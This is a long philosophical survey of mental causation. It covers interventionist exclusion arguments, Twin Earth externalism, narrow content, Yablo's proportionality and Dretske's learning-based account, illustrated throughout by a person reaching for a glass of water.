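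It still sounds wrong to say that the state of Mara's brain did not cause her arm to rise. This is less of a problem if we specify what N1 is being compared with. Having N1 rather than N2 made no difference, but having N1 rather than N3 did, since with N3 she would have sat still. Raatikainen accepts that a neural variable with several possible values can be causally relevant in this way even when the mere presence or absence of N1 is not. On Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's contrastive account, a mental property and its realizer can both cause an action, each in contrast with different alternatives. Mara's intention caused her to reach in contrast with having no such intention, and N1 caused her to reach in contrast with N3. This account keeps a physical cause for her arm's rising without treating the two causes as independent and coincidental, like the shots of a firing squad. But it requires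 us to give up the idea that the reach has one cause regardless of which alternatives we consider.

### Changing a belief by intervention

James Woodward's interventionist theory, which is popular among philosophers of science, connects causes with experiments. Roughly, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. An intervention is a manipulation of a special kind. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, state three conditions, based on Woodward's. I is an intervention variable for C with respect to E just in case:

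1. I causes C.
2. If I causes E, it does so only by way of C.
3. I is statistically independent of anything that causes E by a route that avoids C.

In a drug trial, for example, a coin toss can decide who gets the drug. The toss affects whether people take it, should affect their recovery only through the drug, and has no connection with how ill they were before. Giving the drug to the healthiest patients instead would break the third condition, because those patients might have recovered anyway.

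Michael Baumgartner used this definition to build an exclusion argument. In the version that Gebharter and Sekatskaya develop, it applies to Mara roughly as follows:

1. Suppose her belief causes her to reach. Then some possible intervention on the belief would change whether she reaches.
2. The belief supervenes on her physical state, so anything that changes the belief also changes that physical state.
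3. Supervenience is not causation, so the change in her physical state does not come about by way of the belief.
4. Her physical state also causes her to reach.
5. So anything that changes her belief also affects her reach by a route that avoids the belief.
6. An intervention may not do this, so no intervention on her belief is possible.
7. So her belief does not cause her to reach.

This argument does not depend on the physical being complete or on overdetermination being rare. It therefore counts against any view on which mental states are distinct from physical states and supervene on them, including some forms of dualism.

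Woodward replies that the argument applies the wrong standard. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he contends that exclusion arguments rest on mistakes about what to hold fixed when testing a causal claim. His *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its realizers unchanged. We do not impose this demand elsewhere. To test whether hot water cracks a flask, we heat the water, and we do not object that heating it also makes its molecules move faster. Weslake and several others have proposed changes to interventionist definitions that would make them compatible with nonreductive materialism.

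Baumgartner replied in 2018 that, if we allow such interventions, we cannot tell whether the cause was the belief, the physical state N, or both. This is true, but it counts equally against the claim that only N was the cause. If N guarantees the belief, no possible experiment could remove the belief and leave N in place, and the lack of such an experiment is no evidence about what its result would have been.

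### What brain stimulation can separate

Experimenters can change mental states by acting directly on the brain. In 2009, Michel Desmurget, Angela Sirigu and colleagues reported on patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the researchers stimulated parts of the parietal cortex, patients felt a desire to move a hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' limbs or mouths move, but the patients denied having moved.

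So an experiment can produce either the feeling of intending a movement or the movement without the other. It cannot separate an intention from its realizer, since the current produced each desire to move by changing the patient's brain. But stimulation could in principle decide between the two versions of Mara's model. If an experimenter replaced N1 with N2 and Mara still reached, the first version would be right. If she sat still and insisted that she had been about to take the glass, that would support the second. Nobody can yet control a human brain this precisely, and an experimenter would first need good evidence that N2 realized the same intention.

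### Letting beliefs vary while the brain stays the same

Gebharter and Sekatskaya answer the interventionist argument differently, by weakening supervenience so that a physical state fixes only the probability of a mental state. In their example, a mental variable has the values m1 and m2, and the probability of m1 is 0.75 given physical state p1, 0.5 given p2, 0.25 given p3, and zero given p4. If m1 is Mara's believing that the glass holds water and m2 is her not believing it, she might have either value when her brain is in state p2. An intervention could then change the belief and leave her brain in p2, so the second step of the argument fails.

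They compare their weaker relation between the physical and the mental to a change in how philosophers understand causation. Philosophers once thought that causes necessitate their effects, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more likely. On the weaker relation, the physical still limits the mental, since nobody in p4 could have the belief.

But it gives up what materialists mean by supervenience, since it allows two physically identical people to differ in what they believe about the glass. Gebharter and Sekatskaya note that dualists can also use their proposal to block the argument. As a defence of nonreductive materialism in the usual sense, however, it concedes too much. It also threatens completeness. If changing Mara's belief while her brain stays in p2 would change whether her arm rises, the physical state was not sufficient for the movement.

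### Do mental states cause only mental states?

Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest that someone who wants to keep completeness could say that mental states cause other mental states but nothing physical. Mara's belief could then cause her intention without causing her arm to rise.

Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu have reached similar views without weakening supervenience, by considering which properties make a difference to which. Suppose that Mara's belief and her intention can each have many realizers. If she had lacked the belief, she would not have formed the intention, so the belief makes a difference to it. But if the same belief had had a different realizer, she might have formed the same intention with a realizer other than N1. So the belief is not enough for N1, whose cause is some earlier neural state. This would block Kim's inference that one mental state can cause another only by causing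 its physical base.

Many physical effects, however, are no more specific than an intention. The rising of the glass from the table to Mara's lips is a physical event, and many slightly different movements would have counted as the glass's rising. If she had not intended to drink, the glass would have stayed where it was, and if her intention had involved a slightly different pattern of neural firing, the glass would still have risen. Her intention is therefore a cause of the glass's rising by the same test that makes her belief a cause of her intention. The argument shows at most that mental states do not cause the finest details of physical events. Its defenders could exclude all physical effects only by denying that the rising of a glass is physical, which is hard to believe.

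The view would also preserve less mental causation than it seems to. It would let Mara's beliefs affect her thinking, but we also want her thinking to cause her to get a drink.

### Mental causation for every theory of mind

Kroedel uses a simpler test than List and Menzies do. If one event occurs and a distinct later event would not have occurred without it, he counts the first as a cause of the second. This is only a sufficient condition, so he does not have to define causation, and he does not require causes to be proportional. LePore and Loewer also relied on counterfactual dependence, but they used it to test whether an event's properties are relevant.

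*Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* judges counterfactual conditionals by the similarity of possible worlds, as Lewis did, and stipulates that the past stays as it was until about the time of the imagined change. This helps with cases such as a fire that melts some wax and also gives off smoke. If we imagine the smoke gone but keep what happened earlier, the fire is already burning and the wax still melts, so the melting does not depend on the smoke.

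Kroedel claims that every major theory of mind can allow mental causation if causes are difference-makers. For a reductive materialist, Mara's belief is N, so without the belief N is absent too and her arm stays down. For a nonreductive materialist, every possible realizer guarantees the belief, so without the belief neither N nor any other realizer is present. Her arm again stays down, unless something else would have made it rise.

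A dualist has more difficulty. If the law connecting N with the belief fails in the nearest world without the belief, as in Bennett's argument about dualism, N remains and Mara's arm still rises, so her reach does not depend on her belief. To follow Kroedel, a dualist therefore has to treat the laws connecting mind and brain as harder to break than ordinary laws of physics. Those laws then still hold in the nearest world without the belief, so N is missing too and her arm stays down.

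This makes the test look too easy to pass. An epiphenomenalist could accept the same firm laws and the same conditional, and still say that the belief is a by-product of N with no effect on her arm. Kroedel would answer that if the reach depends on the belief in this way, that is enough for causation. Kim would deny that dependence is enough. The muscle example weakens Kim's demand for a continuous flow of energy, but it does not show that every kind of dependence is causal. A dualist who makes the laws firm enough to pass the test needs a reason for doing so besides making beliefs causes.

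Materialists need no such stipulation, since on their view a world without the belief must differ in N or in something else physical that helps fix the belief. Dependence also captures much of what matters in practice. Mara's brother could keep her from his drink by convincing her that it was vinegar, without knowing anything about neurons.

But when he convinces Mara, he changes her brain as well as her belief. If the content of her belief depends partly on her surroundings, she could have had exactly the same brain without that belief, and her hand would still have gone to the glass. Yablo argues that proportionality can still count such beliefs as causes, but the comparison with red and crimson no longer settles the matter, because nothing inside her guarantees what she believes.

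## Content that depends on the world outside the head

If beliefs depended only on what goes on inside people's heads, anyone in Mara's brain state would share her belief. Philosophers' main reason for doubting this began with a thought experiment in Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours, but the liquid that people there call "water" has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures nobody could tell it from H2O. It quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes.

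Putnam supposes that in 1750, when no one on either planet knew what the liquid they called "water" was made of, an Earthling called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth were exact duplicates, down to their feelings and silent thoughts. He argues that they still meant different things by "water". When Oscar pointed at a glass and called the liquid water, he took it to be the same liquid as most of what the people around him called water, which was H2O. So if a traveller had handed him a glass of XYZ from Twin Earth and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, although chemists could not have discovered the mistake for about another fifty years.

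A human body is mostly H2O, so no one on Twin Earth could be a perfect copy of Oscar. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this flaw. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees are exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applies only to elms. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam would mean beech by "elm". He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head".

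Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reached a conclusion about beliefs similar to Putnam's about words. In Burge's example, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that stiff joints are a symptom. He also comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man living the same life, with the same bodily history, sensations and inner speech, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other ailments, including the one in his thigh. His word "arthritis" would not mean arthritis there, and he would have no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the idea of arthritis. He would lack the belief that he had arthritis in his thigh, and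 probably all his other beliefs about arthritis, although nothing inside him would be different.

Most philosophers accepted externalism, the position that content is often broad. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, calls it "the received view in semantics". But McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that Burge's argument falls far short of showing what its proponents have claimed for it. They include internalists, who defend a kind of content that duplicates share, as well as externalists.

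### Mara and Twin Mara

Suppose Mara has a duplicate on Twin Earth. Twin Mara is thirsty, has a glass of XYZ in front of her, and is the same as Mara inside, if we ignore what her cells contain. Mara's belief is about water. Twin Mara's is about XYZ, or "twater", as Yablo calls it. Both reach for their glasses, and this suggests an argument that what they believe has nothing to do with how they move:

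1. Mara and Twin Mara are alike inside, so the same signals leave their brains and their arms move in the same way.
2. Mara believes that her glass holds water, and Twin Mara believes that hers holds twater.
3. So if we changed the content of Mara's belief and kept everything inside her the same, her arm would move exactly as before.
4. A property of a cause is relevant to an effect only if changing that property, with its rivals kept the same, would change the effect.
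5. So the content of Mara's belief is irrelevant to the movement of her arm.

Dretske compared this predicament to that of a coin in a vending machine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the analogy. A coin is a quarter only if a United States mint produced it. A good counterfeit has the same size and weight but a different origin, and it buys the same can of cola. The machine's designers rely on nearly everything of that size and weight being a real quarter, but the coin's origin has no effect inside the machine. Mara's muscles likewise respond to the signals that reach them, regardless of where the state that sent those signals got its content. Tim Crane discusses this worry in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* and remarks that it would take magic for his relation to Chicago to be immediately responsible for what he does in London.

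In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), Stephen Stich proposed that a psychological theory explaining behaviour should mention only properties that a person shares with every atom-for-atom replica. He called this the principle of psychological autonomy. In his first example, Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or he may merely believe it because he heard it from someone who was guessing. He would write the same answer in either case, so Stich thinks that psychologists should explain the answer by his belief rather than by knowledge.

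But replicas can also differ in what they believe. Stich imagines that in 1700 an ancestor of his hears, from someone he trusts, that lizards dissolve in water. On Twin Earth the ancestor's duplicate hears the same words, and some lizards there do dissolve in XYZ. The ancestor's belief is false and his duplicate's is true, so Stich concludes that they are different beliefs. Beliefs about one's own past raise the same problem. A replica of Stich made a minute ago would say, as Stich does, that he had once tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, but only the replica would be wrong. If psychologists follow the autonomy principle, they cannot use beliefs like these in their laws.

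Stich did not claim to have shown that there are no laws about beliefs. He later admitted that he had offered little support for the principle because he took it to be obvious. In 1978 he said it rested partly on the past success of theories that conformed to it and partly on metaphysical conviction. Someone without that conviction will want to know why step 4 is true.

The usual test is to ask what would have happened if Mara had not believed that the glass held water. She would most likely have thought that it held something else or was empty, and she would have kept her hands in her lap. This is because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, states like N go reliably with beliefs about water in a person's actual surroundings. So her belief passes the test, as the smoke from the fire did when the wax melted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her belief as failing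 because Twin Mara lacks it and reaches anyway, but Twin Earth is a remote possibility.

Step 4 applies the stricter test of screening off, in which we keep N and remove only the content. When critics of Davidson proposed this test, many nonreductive materialists could answer that N guarantees the belief, so there is no possible situation in which Mara has N without the belief. They cannot give this answer for broad content, because Putnam has described such a situation.

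### The effect on each kind of materialism

A reductive materialist can no longer say that believing that the glass holds water is identical with N, since Twin Mara has N without believing it. She can instead identify the belief with a relational property, R, roughly that of having N and having acquired it through the right kind of dealings with H2O. R is also physical, since taps, lakes and nerve cells are all physical. So externalism does not refute reductive materialism, but it removes the advantage that identity seemed to offer, because Mara's brain event may cause something in virtue of N without causing it in virtue of R. Even Kim, who wanted to reduce beliefs, asked in a 1991 passage that Yablo quotes, "How can extrinsic, relational properties be causally efficacious in behavior production?"

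Alternatively, a reductionist could follow Lewis and say that Mara's belief is whatever state plays a certain role, where the role now includes a connection with water. In Mara, that state is N, and N moves her arm. But then her belief causes her reach in the same way that the soprano's plea broke the glass. The belief has a content, but we have no reason yet to think that the content helped cause the reach.

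A nonreductive materialist who has answered the exclusion argument is in much the same position. Bennett's and Shoemaker's replies both had trouble with beliefs that depend on past contact with water. Even if those replies show that a belief and its realizer can both cause the same effect, they do not explain how a fact about lakes could contribute to that effect.

### A content that duplicates share

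O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims. The first is that mental states affect behaviour in virtue of their contents, the second is that the brain's intrinsic properties do not determine those contents, and the third is that the brain affects behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties. According to O'Brien, the most popular response has been to deny or modify the second claim by looking for narrow content, which Mara and Twin Mara would share.

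Carruthers and George Botterill illustrate narrow content with an example in which you and I each think "I am cold". Your thought is about you and mine is about me, so one could be true and the other false. Defenders of narrow content say that, in a sense, we also think the same thing.

Fodor made this precise in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), as Stich explains in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. On his account, a narrow content is a function in the mathematical sense. It takes a thinker's surroundings as input and gives a broad content as output. For the belief that Mara and Twin Mara would both express by saying "There's water in the glass", the function f includes these values:

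- f(Earth) = that the glass holds H2O
- f(Twin Earth) = that the glass holds XYZ

If Mara had grown up on Twin Earth with the same brain, her belief would have been about XYZ. She and her duplicate still have the same f, because their brains are the same. Since N guarantees f, a nonreductive materialist could use Bennett's reply again.

Fodor thought that people's main worry about narrow content was that nobody could say what it was. Mara thinks that the glass holds water and Twin Mara thinks that it holds twater, so neither description gives the content they share. Stich thinks this worry is easy to answer. We can say that someone "believes that [p]" if she believes that p or is a duplicate of someone who does. Both women then believe that [the glass holds water]. They also both believe that [the glass holds twater], which sounds odd but does no harm.

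Stich himself objects that narrow content groups together states with very different causes. If a friend told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would come to believe it. Stich would form the same belief if someone told him, and by his definition the two beliefs have the same narrow content. Unlike her, though, he would also form it on seeing or hearing the cat. Psychologists who sorted beliefs by narrow content therefore could not state many of the generalizations about how beliefs arise. Kenneth Taylor replied that on Fodor's official account the two beliefs may have different narrow contents, since they might be about different things in some contexts. Stich answered that it is unclear what counts as a context, or how we are to imagine people in different ones.

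A more basic complaint is that narrow content isn't content. O'Brien quotes Uriah Kriegel's remark that what we think about when we think of an apple is "not a role or a function, but a fruit". Stich had said in 1978 that whatever duplicates share seems to have no truth value and to refer to nothing, which is a good reason not to call it a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to the vending machine to make the same point. Saying that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value" would give a new name to the size and weight that work the machine, but it would be hard to see what this had to do with value.

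Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have also argued that some content is narrow. A natural defense would be to find an ordinary belief sentence that is true of Mara only if it is true of all her duplicates. One candidate is "She believes that there is something clear and drinkable in front of her", which is also true of Twin Mara. But Burge's argument about "arthritis" seems to apply equally to "drinkable", because people somewhere might use that word a little differently.

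Even if the complaint about the name is unfair, f seems badly suited to causing anything. It records what N would be about in each of many surroundings, and Mara is only ever in one of them. A coin that would be worth 25 cents in one country and nothing in another also has such a function, which depends partly on its size and weight, but we would not say that the function operated the machine. Fodor himself later stopped using narrow content. Brook and Stainton report in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that it is absent from *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), where he explained content by the information that states carry about the world.

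### Reaching for water

Another reply redescribes the effect instead of the cause. On this view, we wanted to explain why Mara reached for water, whereas Twin Mara reached for twater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a nearly identical case. The physical properties of the belief explain why an arm moved forward, while its content explains why the movement was an attempt to get water. If each property has its own effect, they do not compete, so the reply might also deal with the exclusion problem.

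But Mara's movement counts as an attempt to get water because a belief about water caused it. Content then explains the effect much as a painter's having been Vermeer explains why a picture is a Vermeer. The explanation is true, but it does not show that his being Vermeer guided the brush. LePore and Loewer required a causally relevant property to be logically independent of the effect it explains, and being a belief about water does not seem logically independent of being a reach for water. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, also resists the step from broadly described behaviour to broadly described causes. She argues that psychologists can explain people's contentful states using states they identify without mentioning content.

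The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that broad causes would have to act at a distance. If your past dealings with a friend are part of the cause of your waving to her, something you are not in contact with seems to help raise your hand. This objection is weaker than it looks, because those dealings left traces in your brain. An unbroken chain of events runs from the dealings to the wave, just as one runs from the lakes of Mara's childhood to her reach. But the chain passes through N, and it is still an open question whether N's origin makes any difference to the arm's movement.

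Yablo is sympathetic to the idea that Mara and her duplicate do different things, but he would much rather not rest the case on it. Both also stretch out an arm, and he wants content to be relevant to that too. This seems right. When Mara's brother asks why her hand shot across the table, "she thought it was water" is supposed to answer his question, even if he hasn't described the movement as a reach for water.

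### The appeal to explanatory practice

Burge and Baker think that successful explanations are our best guide to what causes what. People explain one another's behaviour by broad contents every day, and so do psychologists. In Stich's own example, Jones jumps up and rushes to the phone because he believes he has won the lottery. If explanations like this conflict with a principle such as step 4, they think we have more reason to doubt the principle.

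The principle also threatens other sciences. Baker points out that Fodor, when he defended narrow content, allowed some special sciences to classify things by their relations. Being a planet, for example, depends on what a body orbits. She argues that his reasons for excluding broad content either fail or exclude every other relational property too. This is a good reply to anyone who says relations can never matter. However, a critic could accept that being a planet matters to some effects and still deny that Mara's history with water matters to the movement of her arm.

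The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to the appeal to practice, citing Kim's *Mind in a Physical World* for both. The first is that the appeal shows at most that content is causally relevant, when the question was how it could be. The second is that explaining is a human activity, while causation happens whether or not anyone explains it, so we cannot simply infer causes from explanations.

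The first objection is fair but limited. The duplicate argument concluded that content is irrelevant. If we have strong evidence that content is relevant, one of the argument's steps is false, even if we cannot say which. The second objection affects how strong that evidence is. People also say that a pill worked because it was a sleeping pill, which explains very little. To know whether "because she thought it was water" is a better explanation, we need an account of what the content contributes.

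### Yablo's threat from within

Yablo distinguishes two threats to mental causes. The threat from below is that neural states displace beliefs as causes. He answered it with the proportionality principle, that a cause should include just enough for its effect. The threat from within is that some internal state displaces broad content, and here his principle seems to support the objection. Mara would have reached for the glass even if she had been the same inside but had no beliefs about water. So her belief includes a detail, its connection with H2O, that was not needed for her to reach.

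Under the principle, a cause fails only if one of its own parts screens it off. A part here is a less specific state that comes with the cause automatically, as being red comes with being crimson. Yablo therefore asks whether the internal state is a part of Mara's belief, and he distinguishes two kinds of intentional state, meaning states that are about something. A thick state has enough internal detail that, without its connections to the world, it would still leave an internal state that could produce the behaviour by itself. A thin state has too little internal detail to leave such a state.

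Yablo grants that the objection may succeed against thick states. But believing that a glass holds water, as we ordinarily understand it, looks thin. Mara might have believed it because she saw someone run the tap, because her brother told her, or because she read "eau" on the bottle. These ways of believing it need not share an internal state that would be enough to move her arm. If the belief does not require any particular internal state, then no such state is part of it, and N does not disqualify it under the proportionality principle.

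The objection works against thin beliefs only with a much stronger requirement, which Yablo calls superproportionality. Under it, c causes e only if c screens off every other candidate cause and no other candidate screens off c. It no longer matters whether the candidates are parts of one another.

Yablo argues that hardly anything could meet this requirement. He first argues, borrowing from Bertrand Russell, that a cause brings about a later effect only through something in between. Mara's brain state raises her arm by sending signals down her nerves. Her arm would still have risen if the signals had occurred without the brain state, but not if the brain state had occurred without the signals. So the signals screen off the brain state. The same reasoning applies to the signals and whatever comes after them, so by this requirement nothing could cause anything later than itself. Nobody concludes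 from this that brain states do not move arms. Yablo thinks we also should not conclude that a belief has no effects just because an internal state occurring at the same time screens it off.

He adds a rough calculation. Suppose that n events occur together and compete to be the cause of e. One of them, cᵢ, survives a rival cⱼ only if two things are true:

- If cᵢ had occurred without cⱼ, e would still have occurred.
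- If cⱼ had occurred without cᵢ, e would not have occurred.

Yablo supposes that each is as likely to be true as false. If the two are also independent, cᵢ has a 1/4 chance of surviving one rival and a (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of surviving all n − 1 of them. Its chance of elimination is therefore 1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance that every candidate is eliminated is

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that a given one is eliminated | Chance that all are eliminated |
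|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 56% |
| 3 | 94% | 82% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98% |

The even odds are debatable, but Yablo notes that any other odds would only make it more likely that all the candidates fail. The formula also assumes that whether a candidate survives one rival is independent of whether it survives another, and that one candidate's elimination is independent of another's. He admits that the last assumption is not strictly true, because a surviving candidate must have eliminated all its rivals, so two candidates can never both survive. Allowing for this lowers the figures only slightly, to 50% for two candidates and 81% for three. By contrast, if a candidate could be eliminated only by a more or less specific version of itself, as with crimson and red, it would take at least four candidates for all of them to be eliminated.

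These percentages show how demanding superproportionality is. They are not estimates about real causes, since whether one event screens off another is not random. Mara's case shows the same thing without numbers. N screens off her belief, because Twin Mara also reaches. But her belief also screens off N, as LePore and Loewer pointed out, so by the stronger requirement neither caused her to reach.

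Yablo's answer works against critics who rely on a comparison with duplicates. It is less effective against someone who thinks, with Kim, that a cause has to produce its effect and that only what is inside Mara can do that, because this objection does not depend on superproportionality. A thin belief still needs some internal state to send the signals on each occasion, so this critic will say that the belief derives its effects from that state.

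### Causes that reach outside

It would help to have cases where an external factor fits an effect better than anything internal does. Yablo offers three models of how this could happen.

In the first, something external unifies the many internal states that would have had the same effect. Yablo borrows an example from Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Many physiological states would count as wanting this, and no anatomist could describe what they have in common without mentioning the roof. Yablo himself gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He might have the belief while thinking of baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes, or while thinking of the city in any of endless other ways, and he would be anxious in all of these cases.

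In the second model, the effect depends on a match between a person's mind and the world. Someone wins a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. An explanation that listed the particular beliefs she used, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, would be too specific. She would still have won if the host had asked other questions about snacks, or if the facts and her beliefs had both been different but still matched.

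The third model adds that the match has to last while things change. To catch a ball, you have to see it. An experience as of a ball at a certain place would not be enough, even if the ball happened to be there, because the ball keeps moving and someone who sees it is well placed to keep track of it. Yablo takes another case from Timothy Williamson. A miner goes on digging because he knows that there is gold in the mine. If he had merely inferred this from a false report that the gold was in one particular spot, his belief would still have been true, but he would probably have discovered the mistake and gone home. This is a good answer to Stich's exam example, because knowledge can make a difference over weeks of digging even if it adds nothing to belief while Jones writes down one sentence.

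Tracking matters to Mara's reach as well. If her brother slides the glass away, her hand follows it because she sees the glass, rather than merely having an experience that happens to match it. So an explanation of how she gets hold of the glass has to mention her relation to something outside her head. But that relation is to the glass, and Twin Mara tracks her own glass equally well. Neither woman could track the difference between H2O and XYZ, because neither could detect it.

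The first model comes closer to the content of Mara's belief. Being about water unifies her seeing the tap, hearing her brother and reading the label, much as being about Paris unifies Yablo's thoughts. However, Yablo's own principle causes a difficulty. The less specific state of either believing that the glass holds water or believing that it holds twater is part of Mara's belief in Yablo's sense. It screens her belief off, because if she had been in that state without believing anything about water, she would have been like Twin Mara and would still have reached for the glass. The case resembles the pigeon that pecked at anything red or wormy, where Jäger's answer was to ignore properties that join unlike things. But water and twater are not so unlike, since both fill the local lakes, come out of the local taps and quench thirst.

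So the best candidate for a cause outside Mara's head may be the fact that her belief, like Twin Mara's, is about whatever drinkable liquid she has lived with. This is still a relation to her surroundings, because a brain that had just come into existence by chance would lack it. It leaves out the chemistry of the liquid, which is all that distinguishes Mara's belief from Twin Mara's, but the chemistry does not seem necessary to explain why a thirsty person puts out her hand.

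## Whether learning and evolution let content shape behaviour

Mara's past dealings with water helped to fix what her belief is about, and they also changed her brain. As a small child she learned to reach for a glass when she was thirsty because what was in the glass often quenched her thirst. Some philosophers think that this is how content comes to shape behaviour. On their view, N moves Mara's arm today partly because of what N occurred alongside while she was learning.

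### Explaining content without presupposing it

Their accounts belong to a wider project of connecting content with properties that are not themselves mental, semantic or normative, as Shea (2013) describes it in *Naturalising Representational Content*. One such property is causal history. The encyclopedia survey *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. It looks equally like both, but it is a picture of Judy and not of Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it. Another is information, where, in the relevant sense, a state F carries information about a condition G if G's probability given F differs from its overall probability, that is, if P(G | F) ≠ P(G). Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, though nobody sent it as a signal.

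Information is not enough for content, because thoughts can be false. Suppose N usually occurs when Mara sees a glass of water, but occasionally occurs when she sees a glass of vinegar. We want to say that N is about water and that she sometimes makes a mistake. But N also carries the information that the glass holds water or vinegar, and if that is its content, she is right in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

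Many try to explain how a state can misrepresent by adding biological function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a state could likewise have the function of indicating water even when it occurs in the presence of vinegar. Kubota (2024) defends Dretske in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護* and finds the idea attractive because it separates representation from mere correlation and allows for error.

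If the project succeeds, it will specify the relational property that a reductionist can identify with Mara's belief when the belief has broad content. This property is physical but does not belong to her brain alone. Shea points out that placing any system in an environment gives its parts new relations of this kind, and that these are ordinary natural facts. The project could also succeed without a full reduction, because generalizations with exceptions could connect content with the physical world closely enough, and a nonreductive materialist could accept those.

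### How learning recruits a state

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* combines information and function to explain how content can matter. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs, given a fixed background. Stich illustrates the theory with a rat in a box where, when a light is on, pressing a bar produces food:

1. A perceptual state of the rat, C, indicates that the light is on. At first C has no connection with pressing the bar.
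2. The rat presses the bar while the light is on and gets food.
3. After some training, C causes the bar-pressing movement, M.
4. C has come to cause M because it indicates that the light is on. So C now has the function of indicating this, and it represents that the light is on.
5. What C represents therefore helps to explain why C causes M.

C is now a belief, or at least a primitive one. Ludwig explains that Dretske treats the rat's desire for food as its tendency to form such a link when a movement brings food.

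Dretske takes Mara's raising her arm to be a process in which an inner state causes the arm to rise. He does not identify this behaviour with the movement alone, since an arm can also rise in a spasm. We can then ask why the process began when it did, or why that inner state causes that movement rather than another.

A triggering cause answers the first question and a structuring cause the second. In Ludwig's example, a fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater, but the thermostat turns on a heater rather than a washing machine because someone wired it that way. In Dretske's own example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and programming make the one lead to the other.

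On this account, the physiologist can explain why Mara's arm rose at noon, while the content of her belief explains why N leads to reaching and not to pushing the glass away. These are explanations of different things, so they need not compete. It also doesn't matter that content depends on things outside her, since those things were present when she learned. In *Mental Causation*, Dretske accepts that meaning is extrinsic and causation is intrinsic, and avoids epiphenomenalism by denying that reasons must cause the behaviour they explain.

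### Did water do the teaching?

Ludwig doubts that learning can be sensitive to what a state indicates. Something local, such as the feeling of liquid in a dry throat, strengthened the link in Mara's brain. If someone had produced that feeling without water, the link would have grown just as strong.

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) suggests an answer, which he develops in replies to reviewers. He describes a rat that sets off from a certain place in a maze, where one of its brain cells fires, and finds food. The firing also correlates with a particular arrangement of landmarks and with a small black dot on the floor. But the rat gets food because of where it started, not because of the dot or how the landmarks looked. Similarly, Mara's early attempts at drinking brought relief because there was water in the glass. The image of a full glass on her retina would have brought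 no relief if the glass had been empty. So water can shape what she learns even if her brain detects only the water's local effects.

This seems a good answer for glasses and lakes, but it may not extend to chemistry. Shea admits that when a frog catches a fly, it may be unclear whether the frog survives because the thing is a fly or because it is a flying nutritious object. It may be just as unclear whether Mara learned to reach because the liquid was H2O or because it quenched thirst. If the second description is better, she and Twin Mara learned from the same feature of their surroundings.

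Another doubt is whether C's indicating the light was a structuring cause. The rat learned from a series of occasions on which C occurred, the light was on and pressing the bar brought food. If C had occurred with the light on those occasions only by luck, the rat would have learned just as well. The structuring causes therefore seem to be these particular co-occurrences rather than the general fact that C indicates the light. Dretske's defenders could reply that the co-occurrences kept happening because C indicated the light, but this makes indication a cause of the structuring causes rather than one of them.

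Dretske's standard for indication also looks too strict. An animal may benefit from fleeing even when a predator is unlikely, so selection can favour a state that is usually wrong. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that some of these failures point towards a better theory.

### Past wiring and present acts

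Ludwig's main objection is to the fifth step. C represents that the light is on only once it has acquired the function of indicating this, and it acquires that function by coming to cause M. So by the time C represents anything, it already causes M. C came to cause M because it indicated during training that the light was on, which is not the same as representing it.

According to Ludwig, Dretske replied at a 1991 meeting that contents are pointers to the facts that did the structuring. Similarly, we might say that someone sits on a council because she is its elected member. Strictly, the votes put her there, and she was not the elected member until people had cast them, but we learn from the word "elected" that votes were responsible. Ludwig objects that a pointer to a cause is not itself a cause, which seems right. He also asks why we do not simply mention the past information. But we usually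 have no record of what someone's brain states indicated during childhood, so an explanation that points to this can still be informative.

Beliefs also lead people to do things they have never practised. In Ludwig's example, believing that you have insulted him might lead him to hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If a napkin caught fire, Mara might pour the glass over it, something she has never done before. Her history of drinking would explain why N leads her to reach when she is thirsty, but not why it led her to pour. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admits that he had not extended his account to novel behaviour in the way Melnyk demanded, but says that it can be extended and that a chapter of his book was about this.

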